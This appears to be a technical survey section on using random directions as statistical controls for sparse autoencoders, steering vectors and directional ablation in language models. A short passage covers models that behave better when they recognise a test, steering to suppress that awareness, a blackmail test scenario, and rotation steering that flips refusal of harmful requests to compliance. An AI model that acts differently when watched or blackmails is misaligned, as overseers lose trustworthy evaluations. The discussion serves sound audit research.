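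The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye the few images that scored highest on each direction. For a random direction, these images mostly share strong activity in the few neurons with the largest weights, so they tend to resemble one another. People can also fit a caption to almost any such set after seeing it, such as "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke" for one random direction. Bau and colleagues used a much larger set of locations and fixed the concepts in advance, so a mixture that looks coherent in ten images could easily fail their test.

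Their score counts different concepts, so 50 rotated axes that all detected sky would add only one to the total. The 80% drop may therefore overstate the fall in the share of interpretable axes. Still, the fixed rule makes this much better evidence than the inspection by eye, and the rule's labels agree reasonably well with human judgement. For units in the last convolutional layer that people found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people.

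Whether neurons should beat a random basis depends on the layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls a basis privileged if something in the network encourages features to align with its axes. A ReLU does this because it acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no such operation, so one could rotate it and build the reverse rotation into the weights that read from it without changing the model's output. Residual-stream coordinates should therefore do no better than random directions.

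### Dictionary directions and random directions

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) included random directions when they evaluated sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They computed auto-interpretability scores for 150 directions from each of five sources in the residual stream of a small Pythia model. The sources were the autoencoder's dictionary, the model's own coordinates, random directions, principal components, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions with statistically independent activity.

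The dictionary scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but its advantage shrank with depth. It was comparable to ICA by layer 4 and showed minimal improvement in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or that language models may be poor at describing features that mainly affect the output.

This comparison changes sparsity as well as direction. A latent has a learned threshold and is active on few tokens. For the random directions, Cunningham and colleagues only replaced negative values with zero, which leaves a direction active on about half of all tokens if its values centre on zero. Sparse activity is easier to describe, so some of the dictionary's advantage could come from sparsity. A fairer control would give random directions the same sparsity as learned ones.

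### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built such controls in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which appeared in February 2026 and which they revised later that year. They trained ordinary autoencoders alongside three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions are random and never change. The encoder, which determines when each latent is active, trains as usual.
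- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights are random and never change. Training sets only the activation thresholds and the directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction starts at random and can move, but it must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder trains as usual.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions and about 160 active at a time. The paper reports that the baselines match trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

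Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. The probing test picks the latents most associated with a concept, such as positive sentiment, and uses them to classify texts. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing test might swap latent values from "Tokyo" into "Paris" and check that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The editing score averages success at changing one fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing would also score about 0.5.

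| BatchTopK autoencoder, layer 12 | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every measure. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which is poor at editing, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is worse at probing. Explained variance followed a similar pattern for JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a threshold for each latent. It was 0.85 when fully trained, 0.79 with a soft-frozen decoder, 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder.

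Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, which affects their interpretability scores because the score depends on when a latent is active, not on where its direction points. The soft-frozen baseline scored 0.88, close to the trained model's 0.90. With a frozen encoder, where the activation patterns are random projections, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reran the standard tests with different random seeds on one fixed autoencoder, also from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Two single-run scores for one-latent probing had to differ by at least 0.035 to be distinguishable, so the gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is within the noise. A version of the test with 113 datasets instead of five lowers that threshold to 0.004. Repeating the frozen baselines on that version would make much smaller differences detectable.

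The revised paper also reports significance tests over three training seeds. The trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and they were significantly better at one-latent probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Those 20 editing results were all among the 24 comparisons with fully frozen versions, and none of the six with the soft-frozen decoder was significant. Tests with three seeds can easily miss a moderate difference, so the nonsignificant results do not show that the autoencoders performed equally well.

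The editing results are a useful test of a baseline only where the trained autoencoders clearly beat doing nothing. In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, they scored only 0.51 to 0.53, barely better than doing nothing, so a baseline could match them with almost no improvement. At layer 12, the trained BatchTopK autoencoder gained 0.22 over doing nothing and the frozen decoder gained 0.05.

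### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

A cosine of 0.8 sounds like a tight limit, but it allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. Let u be the random start and w any unit vector orthogonal to it. The direction

d = 0.8u + 0.6w

has length 1 and satisfies the limit, and its cosine with w is 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, chance cosines have a standard deviation of 0.021, so 0.6 is about 29 standard deviations from zero. Training can therefore give a soft-frozen direction a very strong alignment with a feature that had nothing to do with its start.

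A large dictionary also raises the cosine a latent can reach, though only a little. Among 73,728 random starts, the one closest to a given feature has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, and turning that start as far as the limit allows raises the cosine to 0.67. If five latents with unrelated starts each turn that far towards the same feature, their sum has a cosine of 0.86 with it.

Korznikov and colleagues argue in an appendix that the limit rules out learned features, because the probability that a given feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any latent's starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation is sound, but it shows only that no latent can point almost exactly at the feature. It does not justify their description of the movements as vanishingly small.

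Their test of stricter limits suggests that the movement accounts for much of the result. The table also includes the frozen decoder with the same kind of random start, which is equivalent to a limit of 1.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest cosine with an orthogonal feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
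| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues describe probing and editing as largely stable across the three soft limits. Over the full range, editing falls from 0.73 to 0.56 as the constraint on the directions tightens. The differences between neighbouring soft limits are smaller than the variation between seeds, but editing drops by 0.12 between the 0.95 limit and the frozen decoder, well above that variation. Even the 0.95 limit allows a cosine of 0.31, about 15 chance standard deviations. One-latent probing shows no such trend, so it is a poor measure of whether the directions have learned anything.

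They chose the limit of 0.8 after noticing that an autoencoder's reconstruction levels off while its directions are still close to their starting points. They call this lazy training. One autoencoder had an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end. If directions stayed near their random starting points throughout training, the directions of two autoencoders trained from different starts would match little better than those of two random dictionaries.

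*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports short training runs where reconstruction looks finished but the agreement between learned directions is within 1.5% of the random level. With longer training, autoencoders for one layer of Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, whatever the dictionary size. Near-random agreement early in training is therefore weak evidence about a fully trained dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2 support this. Over half of the trained latents had a match with a cosine above 0.7 in nearly every other run, whereas two soft-frozen latents from separate random starts would have a cosine of only about 0.5 even if both leaned as far as possible towards the same feature.

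The February version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current autoencoders do not reliably decompose a model's mechanisms. The revised abstract claims only that current metrics cannot establish that autoencoders have learned meaningful features. This narrower conclusion holds, especially for interpretability scores and one-latent probing. The stronger claim that random directions do as well as learned ones is wrong, because learned directions did better on reconstruction everywhere and on editing at layer 12, the only layer where the editing test could have shown a difference.

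### Isotropic and covariance-matched starts

The appendices compare isotropic starting directions with covariance-matched ones. In the BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12, the choice made a large difference:

| Random part | Starting directions | Explained variance | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Isotropic | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder | Covariance-matched | 0.57 | 0.55 |
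| Frozen encoder | Isotropic | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Frozen encoder | Covariance-matched | 0.11 | 0.40 |

Covariance-matched directions help the decoder because they lie mostly where the activations vary, so 160 of them can rebuild more of each activation. They probably hurt the encoder because latents that all read the same few dominant directions activate on much the same inputs. The encoder pattern held in all six combinations of model, layer and design, and the decoder pattern held in five. In the sixth, a JumpReLU autoencoder on Llama, the covariance-matched decoder explained none of the variance and its probes scored exactly 0.50, which looks like a failed training run. The paper's main results use the better start for each baseline, which gives a stronger null. The tables do not include a soft-frozen decoder with covariance-matched starts.

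### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and summed about 20 of them, at varying strengths, for each data point. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active latents, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

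When all features were equally common, two standard designs explained 67% of the variance but each recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance and recovered 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction therefore does not imply that a design has found the right features. Recovery was still far above chance, since the closest of 3,200 random directions would typically have a cosine of only 0.35 with a given feature.

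Interference is also high in this setting. With 20 unit-strength features active in 100 dimensions, it has a standard deviation of about 0.45 on any one reading, whereas with 160 active in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions it would be 0.26.

The fourth design, TopK, did better in this test and on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features. On that benchmark, at 20 active latents, the average best cosine was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues discount this advantage because frozen versions of TopK scored nearly as well as the trained version on Gemma's activations. But they had argued that those scores cannot be used to tell whether an autoencoder has found the true features, so similar scores cannot show that TopK failed to find them.

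*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives more direct evidence that learned directions contain information. On small problems with known features, it takes an initial dictionary and improves it with a slower method. A TopK autoencoder's directions started with a 0.87 match to the true features and reached 0.94 within five rounds. Random directions started at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level.

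### Frozen decoders on satellite data

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the frozen-decoder control to AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite imagery as a 64-dimensional vector for each 10-metre pixel. As they point out, sparse coding researchers already knew that random dictionaries can do well when only the encoder trains. On AlphaEarth, the trained autoencoders left one-eighth as much variance unexplained as the random dictionary, compared with about one-third in Gemma.

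The random dictionary shared two properties with the trained one that might have looked like signs of learning. Its latents varied over short distances on the ground, and they matched few of 20 groups of land-cover concepts, whereas a typical raw dimension matched 12. Benson and colleagues attribute both properties to sparsity. The concept count is also a weak test of meaning, because most trained latents matched no group, and a latent that responds to nothing recognisable scores as well as one that responds only to water.

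## Random directions as controls for steering

An autoencoder's latents can describe activations well even if the model doesn't use them. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers use it as a steering vector. The usual control is a random vector of the same length.

Most steering vectors come from contrastive activation addition, the averaging of differences between paired prompts described earlier. If v is the resulting vector, rescaled to length 1, each activation h after the prompt becomes

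h′ = h + cv

where the coefficient c sets the strength.

### Random vectors also change behaviour

A large enough push in any direction will change what a model writes. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories towards or away from events of a type it labels SOCIAL, and compared the results with one random direction. At strength 16, the random direction alone lowered the SOCIAL rate by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with this control, steering towards SOCIAL events raised the rate by 23.7 points, and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the changes were +17.1 and −24.4 points, so the choice of baseline determines which effect looks stronger.

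In a study of chest X-rays, *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared each steering vector with 20 random vectors at the same layer and strength. In the CheXOne model, all the selected vectors scored within or near the random range. In MedGemma, a vector built from text about pneumonia clearly beat the random ones. The score was F1 at a fixed decision threshold, which can rise simply because steering makes the model report pneumonia more often.

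A large advantage over random vectors does not show what a steering vector represents. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five Gaussian vectors of the same length as the steering vector as controls, and the standardised effect of steering was between 4.84 and 5.06 against each one. When the researchers reversed the answer encoding, the average effect fell to zero, so part of the original effect seems to depend on the answer format.

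Few studies use enough random vectors for a strict test. Even 20 cannot give a p-value below 1/21.

### Equal length is not an equal dose

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. A common measure of the disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without steering, p, and with it, q:

KL = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

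The sum runs over all possible next tokens y. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so it has a minimum at c = 0, where its slope is zero. For small pushes, the leading term is therefore quadratic:

KL ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

The Fisher information F is a d × d matrix that describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to movement in each direction. Suppose vᵀFv is 0.02 for a steering vector and 0.0002 for a random one. At a steering coefficient of c = 10, the steering vector produces a KL divergence of 1 and the random vector produces 0.01. To reach a KL divergence of 0.1, the steering vector needs c = 3.2 and the random vector needs c = 32.

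Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured how much this sensitivity varies. They computed the second derivatives of a behavioural loss with respect to the steering vector, which form a matrix whose main term is the Fisher information. Across 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the largest eigenvalue was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest. They approximated only 40 of the several thousand eigenvalues in each case, so the full range is probably wider.

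Steering vectors had 1% to 5% of their squared length in the 15 most sensitive directions. By the k/d rule, a random vector in 4,096 dimensions has about 0.4% (15/4,096) there, so it would usually disturb the model less than a steering vector of equal length. The small sensitive part of a steering vector can cause most of the disturbance. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing 2.6% of a steering vector's squared length cut the KL divergence during generation to between a third and a quarter of its original value.

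Matching the covariance of random control directions to that of the activations does not ensure an equal effective dose either. The 15 most sensitive directions overlapped with the top 15 principal components of the activations little more than two random subspaces would.

Azizi and colleagues' random control also weakens their claim that steering along the sensitive directions reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions. They base this claim on the model favouring the unwanted token on 53% to 100% of inputs. But their random vectors gave rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions, and 19 of the 36 rates for the sensitive directions are no higher than 86%. A rate above 50% is therefore weak evidence of a reversal.

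### An audit at matched KL divergence

Luo and colleagues designed their SteerCheck audit around the dose problem. They give every direction its own coefficient, chosen so that the average KL divergence on neutral prompts is between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens. The search for the coefficient never uses the behaviour scores. If s is the behaviour score and ∇s its gradient, a small push changes s by about c v·∇s. Solving the KL formula for c at a fixed divergence κ gives

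change in s ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

At a fixed KL divergence, a direction's effect on a behaviour depends on how well the direction aligns with the behaviour's gradient, relative to how much it changes the model's output.

In their main test, Luo and colleagues steered layer 28 of Qwen3-14B with a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The score was the margin between two candidate answers, averaged over 128 test items. They compared the vector with 320 draws from each of three null families: isotropic directions, random directions within the top eight principal components of the activations, and vectors recomputed after randomly flipping the signs of the pairs' differences.

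The real vector raised the margin by 4.23.

| Null family | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that beat the real vector | Corrected p-value | Spread of cosines with the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| Principal-component | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.34 |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.58 |

At a threshold of 0.01, the steering vector passed against the isotropic and principal-component families of random directions but failed against the sign-randomised family. It could still have passed a comparison if two random draws had scored above it.

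The isotropic draws raised the margin by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real effect. If the response were linear, this average would be zero, because v and −v are equally likely and their effects would cancel. The disturbance itself must therefore raise the margin, perhaps by making the model less confident in the answers it would otherwise give. The real vector's effect depends mostly on its direction, since adding its negative lowered the margin by 3.90.

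The spread of 0.34 for the principal-component draws also implies that about nine-tenths of the vector's squared length lies in the top eight components. If a share s of the squared length lies in that eight-dimensional subspace, the cosines between the vector and random directions in the subspace have a mean square of s/8, which gives s ≈ 0.9 here. Some of this overlap could be circular, because a concept that differs between the paired prompts adds to the variance of their activations.

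### Why a little alignment goes a long way

Luo and colleagues pooled all 960 random directions and compared each one's effect with its cosine similarity to the real vector. Directions with a cosine of 0.3 had 73% of the real vector's effect.

Matching the KL divergence can explain this. Suppose a direction has cosine t with the real vector, and the rest of it has no effect on the behaviour and is R times less sensitive, in the sense of vᵀFv. Ignoring any interaction between the two parts, its share of the real effect at equal KL divergence is

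t / √(t² + (1 − t²)/R)

At equal length, the share would be just t. The table uses R = 10, a value that roughly fits the measurements.

| Cosine with the real vector | Measured share of the real effect | Expected at equal KL, R = 10 | Expected at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 54% | 36% | 12% |
| 0.30 | 73% | 70% | 30% |
| 0.49 | 85% | 87% | 49% |
| 0.69 | 91% | 95% | 69% |
| 0.90 | 97% | 99% | 90% |

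A partly aligned direction disturbs the model less per unit of length, so matching by KL divergence gives it a larger coefficient, which restores most of the lost effect. At low cosines, the measured share of the effect is higher than the formula predicts, as expected if any disturbance raises the score. Matching therefore makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes partly aligned null directions much harder to outperform.

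Luo and colleagues conclude that the vector outperforms nearly orthogonal directions, but that its effect does not distinguish it from nearby directions. They also built directions with a known cosine to the gradient of the behaviour score. Raising this cosine from 0.02 to 0.20 raised the effect only from 1.70 to 4.27. The real vector has a cosine of 0.15 with the gradient. Based on the constructed directions, the predicted effect at that cosine is about 3.95, close to the observed 4.23.

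### Why sign-flipped vectors stay aligned

Flipping signs at random does not reliably remove the concept. Although the average of many random flips is zero, each flipped vector has a nonzero length, and after rescaling it often points along the original.

Let dᵢ be the activation difference for pair i and u the real steering vector. Split each difference into a part along u and a remainder at right angles to it:

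dᵢ = pᵢu + rᵢ

A sign-randomised vector is Σεᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its component along u is Σεᵢpᵢ. Since the signs are independent, the products of different terms average zero, so the component's mean square is Σpᵢ². By the same reasoning, the mean squared length of the whole vector is Σ‖dᵢ‖². The typical size of the cosine is therefore about

A = √(Σpᵢ² / Σ‖dᵢ‖²)

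Adding more pairs does not reduce the alignment, because both sums grow in proportion. If every pair's difference has a cosine of 0.6 with the steering vector, the flipped vectors have a spread of about 0.6, whether there are 100 pairs or 100,000. For the sycophancy vector, A was 0.61 and the measured spread was 0.58. In simulations covering three sets of prompts and seven layers each, the spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92 and had a correlation of 0.98 with A.

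In the extreme case where every pair has the same difference, each flipped vector is a multiple of the real vector, and rescaling turns it into either the real vector or its negative. About half the null draws then match the real vector exactly, so the p-value is about 0.5 however strongly the vector affects behaviour. Without rescaling, flipped vectors from 100 identical pairs would typically be a tenth as long as the real one and easy to tell apart from it, but they would also disturb the model much less.

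This null may be harder to beat for steering vectors that work better. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering is more reliable when the pairs' differences agree more closely in direction. Closer agreement also raises A.

### What the sign-randomised test can establish

The test is valid if the two members of each pair are exchangeable, so that either could count as the positive one. The real vector is then one more draw, however closely the other draws align with it. Alignment does affect the test's power, its ability to detect a real effect. All four draws that beat the sycophancy vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they were close copies. Their stronger results are little evidence that the vector lacks a specific effect.

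Exchangeability is doubtful here because the positive answer in each training pair begins with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". Swapping the two changes the first word of the answer as well as the attitude towards the user, so a vector that merely makes the model say "No" could outperform the sign-randomised draws. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order prevents them from testing this assumption within their data.

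They recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines alongside the p-value. Both can be computed from stored activations without running the model again.

### The tail test and the positive controls

An average can hide items on which steering backfires. Luo and colleagues therefore also required the vector to beat each null family on the seventh-smallest effect among the 128 items, which approximates the fifth percentile. The sycophancy vector scored −1.50 and failed this test against all three families (corrected p = 0.97, 0.87 and 0.79).

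Luo and colleagues call this a failure to establish the claim, because they never measured how large an effect the tail test could detect. This caution is fair, but the comparison with isotropic draws is more informative than a near miss would be, since a p-value of 0.97 means that 310 of the 320 random directions had a better tail than the real vector. A strong vector probably spreads its effects more widely across items than a random one does, helping many and harming a few.

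To check whether anything could pass both tests against all three families, they ran the audit on four more cases, with 512 items and 999 draws per family. The two behaviours were switching from English to French, which should be easy to steer, and detoxification.

| Model and behaviour | Average effect | Tail effect | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, French | 12.5 | 7.17 | Yes |
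| Qwen3-14B, detoxification | 1.12 | −0.29 | No |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, French | 1.23 | 0.53 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, detoxification | 2.65 | 0.61 | Yes |

These results are less reassuring about the sycophancy test than they look, because its sign-randomised vectors were built differently, with exactly eight positive and eight negative signs in each block of 16 pairs. Any component that all the pairs share then cancels, so these null vectors should keep less of the original direction, making it easier for the real vector to outperform them. If the pairs were identical, the null vectors would all be zero. The balanced draws also can't include the real arrangement, in which every sign is positive, so the real vector can't strictly be treated as one more draw.

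The three passes were also fragile. None of them survived a sensitivity analysis that allowed a slight departure from exchangeability.

### Opposing the user or correcting a mistake

Comparing a steering vector with random vectors cannot show whether steering makes a model correct errors or simply disagree more. Luo and colleagues tested for this difference with 64 new facts, each in two prompts, one from a user who is wrong and one from a user who is right. They scored the answers of two models in two ways. In all four cases, steering raised the score for correcting the wrong user, the result a steering paper would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score for agreeing with the right user.

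Human raters then judged longer answers. Steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, with no loss when the user was right. In Qwen3-14B, whose steering vector had outperformed two families of random directions, the gain was 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The effect also carried over poorly to new questions. On 1,024 items from a different source, steering improved the average margin in Qwen by 0.37 but did not make its choices more accurate. It improved neither measure in DeepSeek or Gemma 3 27B.

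### Rotating within a random plane

Some methods rotate activations instead of adding a vector. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) define a plane by a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and the main direction in which such separating directions vary across layers. They rotate an activation's component in this plane to a chosen angle, keeping its length fixed. In six models, increasing the angle through a full circle moved the response to harmful requests from refusal to compliance and back.

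The control used the same procedure with a plane spanned by two random directions. It had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models. In the sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, behaviour changed erratically, and the answers were often incoherent or irrelevant.

Rotating in the random plane probably moved the activations much less than rotating in the steering plane. A random plane in d dimensions contains on average 2/d of an activation's squared length. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions, the component in the plane is about 2.4% as long as the activation, so even a half-turn moves the activation by only about 4.7% of its length. If the component in the steering plane were 20% as long as the activation, a half-turn would move it by 40%. The random rotation may therefore have had no effect mainly because it moved the activations so little. A better control would be a random plane that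 contained as much of the activation as the steering plane, or one in which rotation produced the same KL divergence.

Vu and Nguyen also tried planes spanned by the refusal direction and one random direction. Steering became weaker and less smooth in most models but remained robust in Qwen2.5-7B. Rotating an activation in such a plane still reverses its component along the refusal direction, so this control tests only the choice of the second axis.

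### Steering in safety audits

Laboratories now use steering to test models before release. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so auditors try to suppress the directions linked to this recognition, which is called evaluation awareness. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses such experiments in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* quotes a similar passage from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which reports modest effects on a range of alignment tests.

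If steering a model to suppress evaluation awareness makes it behave worse, the auditor has to know whether the cause is the lost awareness or just the perturbation of the model's activations. The UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. According to gentic.news, vectors built from unrelated contrasts, such as one about how objects are placed on shelves, changed the blackmail rate as much as the evaluation-awareness vectors did.

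The article concludes that this undermines unrelated vectors as a neutral control. But a control can still be useful if it changes behaviour, because its purpose is to measure how much this kind of steering changes behaviour when the vector is unrelated to the concept. If the report is accurate, the change in blackmail cannot be attributed to evaluation awareness, though awareness might still matter.

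Unrelated contrast vectors also have advantages over the random families in the sycophancy audit. Like the differences between unrelated prompts described earlier, they share the uneven spread of activations but are not constructed to point along the concept. Matching them by KL divergence would equalise the strength of the interventions.

Random directions also need the same tuning as the real steering direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) steered a model that writes a marker on 98.2% of benchmark questions and 4.4% of ordinary chats. For each direction, the researchers tried 11 sets of layers at three strengths, from 4% to 12% of the typical activation length, and kept the setting that produced the largest change while reducing accuracy by no more than five points. One direction lowered the marker rate on benchmark questions to 76.0%. Searching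 the same 33 settings for each random direction would show how much of that drop comes from choosing the best setting.

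## Random directions as controls for removing a direction

Steering tests whether adding a direction can produce a behaviour. To test whether a network needs a direction, researchers remove it and see what the network can no longer do. They call this directional ablation. If v is a unit vector, the ablated activation is

x′ = x − (x · v)v

For example, if x = (1, 2, 2) and v = (0, 0.6, 0.8), the inner product is 2.8, and subtracting 2.8v from x gives x′ = (1, 0.32, −0.24), which is orthogonal to v. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues applied this operation at every layer of several chat models, which then largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

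The usual control for removing a direction is to remove a random one. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction linked to a behaviour it calls derailing, in two runs of 50 items each. Derailments fell from 21 to 9 in the first run and from 23 to 5 in the second. Removing one random direction left 19 and 23 derailments, though it did change the wording of 42 and 44 answers. But comparing the real direction with a single random one cannot give a p-value below 1/2.

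### How little a random direction removes

If activations have covariance Σ, removing a unit direction v removes a fraction vᵀΣv / tr Σ of their variance. For an isotropic random direction in d dimensions, the expected fraction is 1/d however uneven the spectrum is, because the direction's squared entries average 1/d. The standard deviation of the fraction is about √(2/d_eff)/d, where d_eff is the effective dimension.

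In the earlier example with ten dominant directions in 4,096 dimensions, removing a random direction removes 0.024% of the variance, give or take 0.005 percentage points. Each dominant direction holds 5%, about 200 times as much. Removing any one dominant direction could therefore do more damage than removing any random direction, regardless of what the dominant direction encodes.

Henry (2026) shows in *Geometric Evolution Maps* how comparison with a random direction can inflate a result. For 17 concepts in 29 language models, Henry measured the distance between the average activations of sentences with and without the concept, relative to the spread of the activations. Removing the concept's direction reduced this separation at the final layer by 66.3% on average, and removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. The median ratio of the first reduction to the second was about 2,550.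 Henry does not treat this ratio as an effect size, because it doubles whenever a model's width doubles.

Instead, he relies on the concept direction beating all ten random ones in each of 472 combinations of model and concept. That comparison does not depend on width, but he had already dropped the 21 combinations in which removing the concept direction did not reduce separation. The concept direction is also the difference between the two groups' averages. Removing such a direction closes much of the gap at that layer even for arbitrary groups of sentences, though later layers can reopen it. Directions fitted to shuffled labels would test for this.

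Ablation can also move the mean. The formula sets the component along v to zero, which need not be a neutral value for the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes this point about setting the outputs of network components to zero. Suppose the mean's squared length is 99 times the total variance, as in the most anisotropic models described earlier. Removing a direction with a cosine of only 0.1 to the mean then shifts every activation by a squared distance of 0.01 × 99, about as much as the total variance. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would shift it by 2.4% of that variance. Mean ablation avoids the shift by setting the component to its average value:

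x′ = x − ((x − μ) · v)v

### Controls that remove as much variance

*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports that ablating its learned direction removed 1.6% to 4.8% of the variance in five sets of representations. Ablating random directions removed 0.05% to 0.26% on average, and none of the 500 draws removed as much as the learned one. Since the learned direction has high variance, a fair control for the effect of removing it should have high variance too.

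A covariance-matched random direction removes about 1/d_eff of the variance on average. In the example this is 2.5%, roughly 100 times the average for an isotropic random direction. To match the variance of a particular direction exactly, a researcher can combine two orthogonal random directions, a with high variance and b with low variance, as cos(θ)a + sin(θ)b and adjust θ.

The same study also removed a direction fitted to shuffled labels, which left its probe's performance largely unchanged. The strength of this control depends on the fitting method. A difference of means fitted to shuffled labels behaves like a covariance-matched random direction. Ordinary least squares fitted to random labels tends to give low-variance directions, and removing the fitted direction removes at most 1/d of the variance on average.

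Researchers who remove autoencoder latents can use random latents with similar activation frequency and strength as controls. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) removed 26 latents associated with a model correcting itself while being steered, and the rate of self-correction fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing 26 matched random latents instead raised the rate slightly, to 4.2%. The control used only three random sets, which gives some evidence about the direction of the effect but is too few for a strict test.

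Removing two directions with equal variance may not disturb the output equally, for the same reason that adding two vectors of equal length may not.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the control for removing many directions at once. They wanted to know whether BERT uses grammatical information to predict words, since a probe shows only that the information is present.

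Elazar and colleagues removed each property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). This method trains a linear classifier to predict the property and projects out the directions the classifier uses. It repeats this on what remains until no classifier does better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy without any removal was 94%.

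| Property removed | Directions removed, of 768 | Accuracy after targeted removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

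Removing grammatical relations caused a drop of 87 points, which without the control would make them look like the most important property. But removing 738 random directions, which leaves only 30 dimensions, caused a drop of 82 points. The evidence that parts of speech matter is much better. A probe could predict phrase boundaries well above the majority rate, yet removing them did no harm.

A second control gave the model the labels for the removed property and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%. Removing grammatical relations had therefore probably destroyed other information too.

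Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With INLP, removing random directions now lowered accuracy more than removing the targeted directions for two of the three. For grammatical relations, accuracy was 8.7% after targeted removal and 4.7% after random removal.

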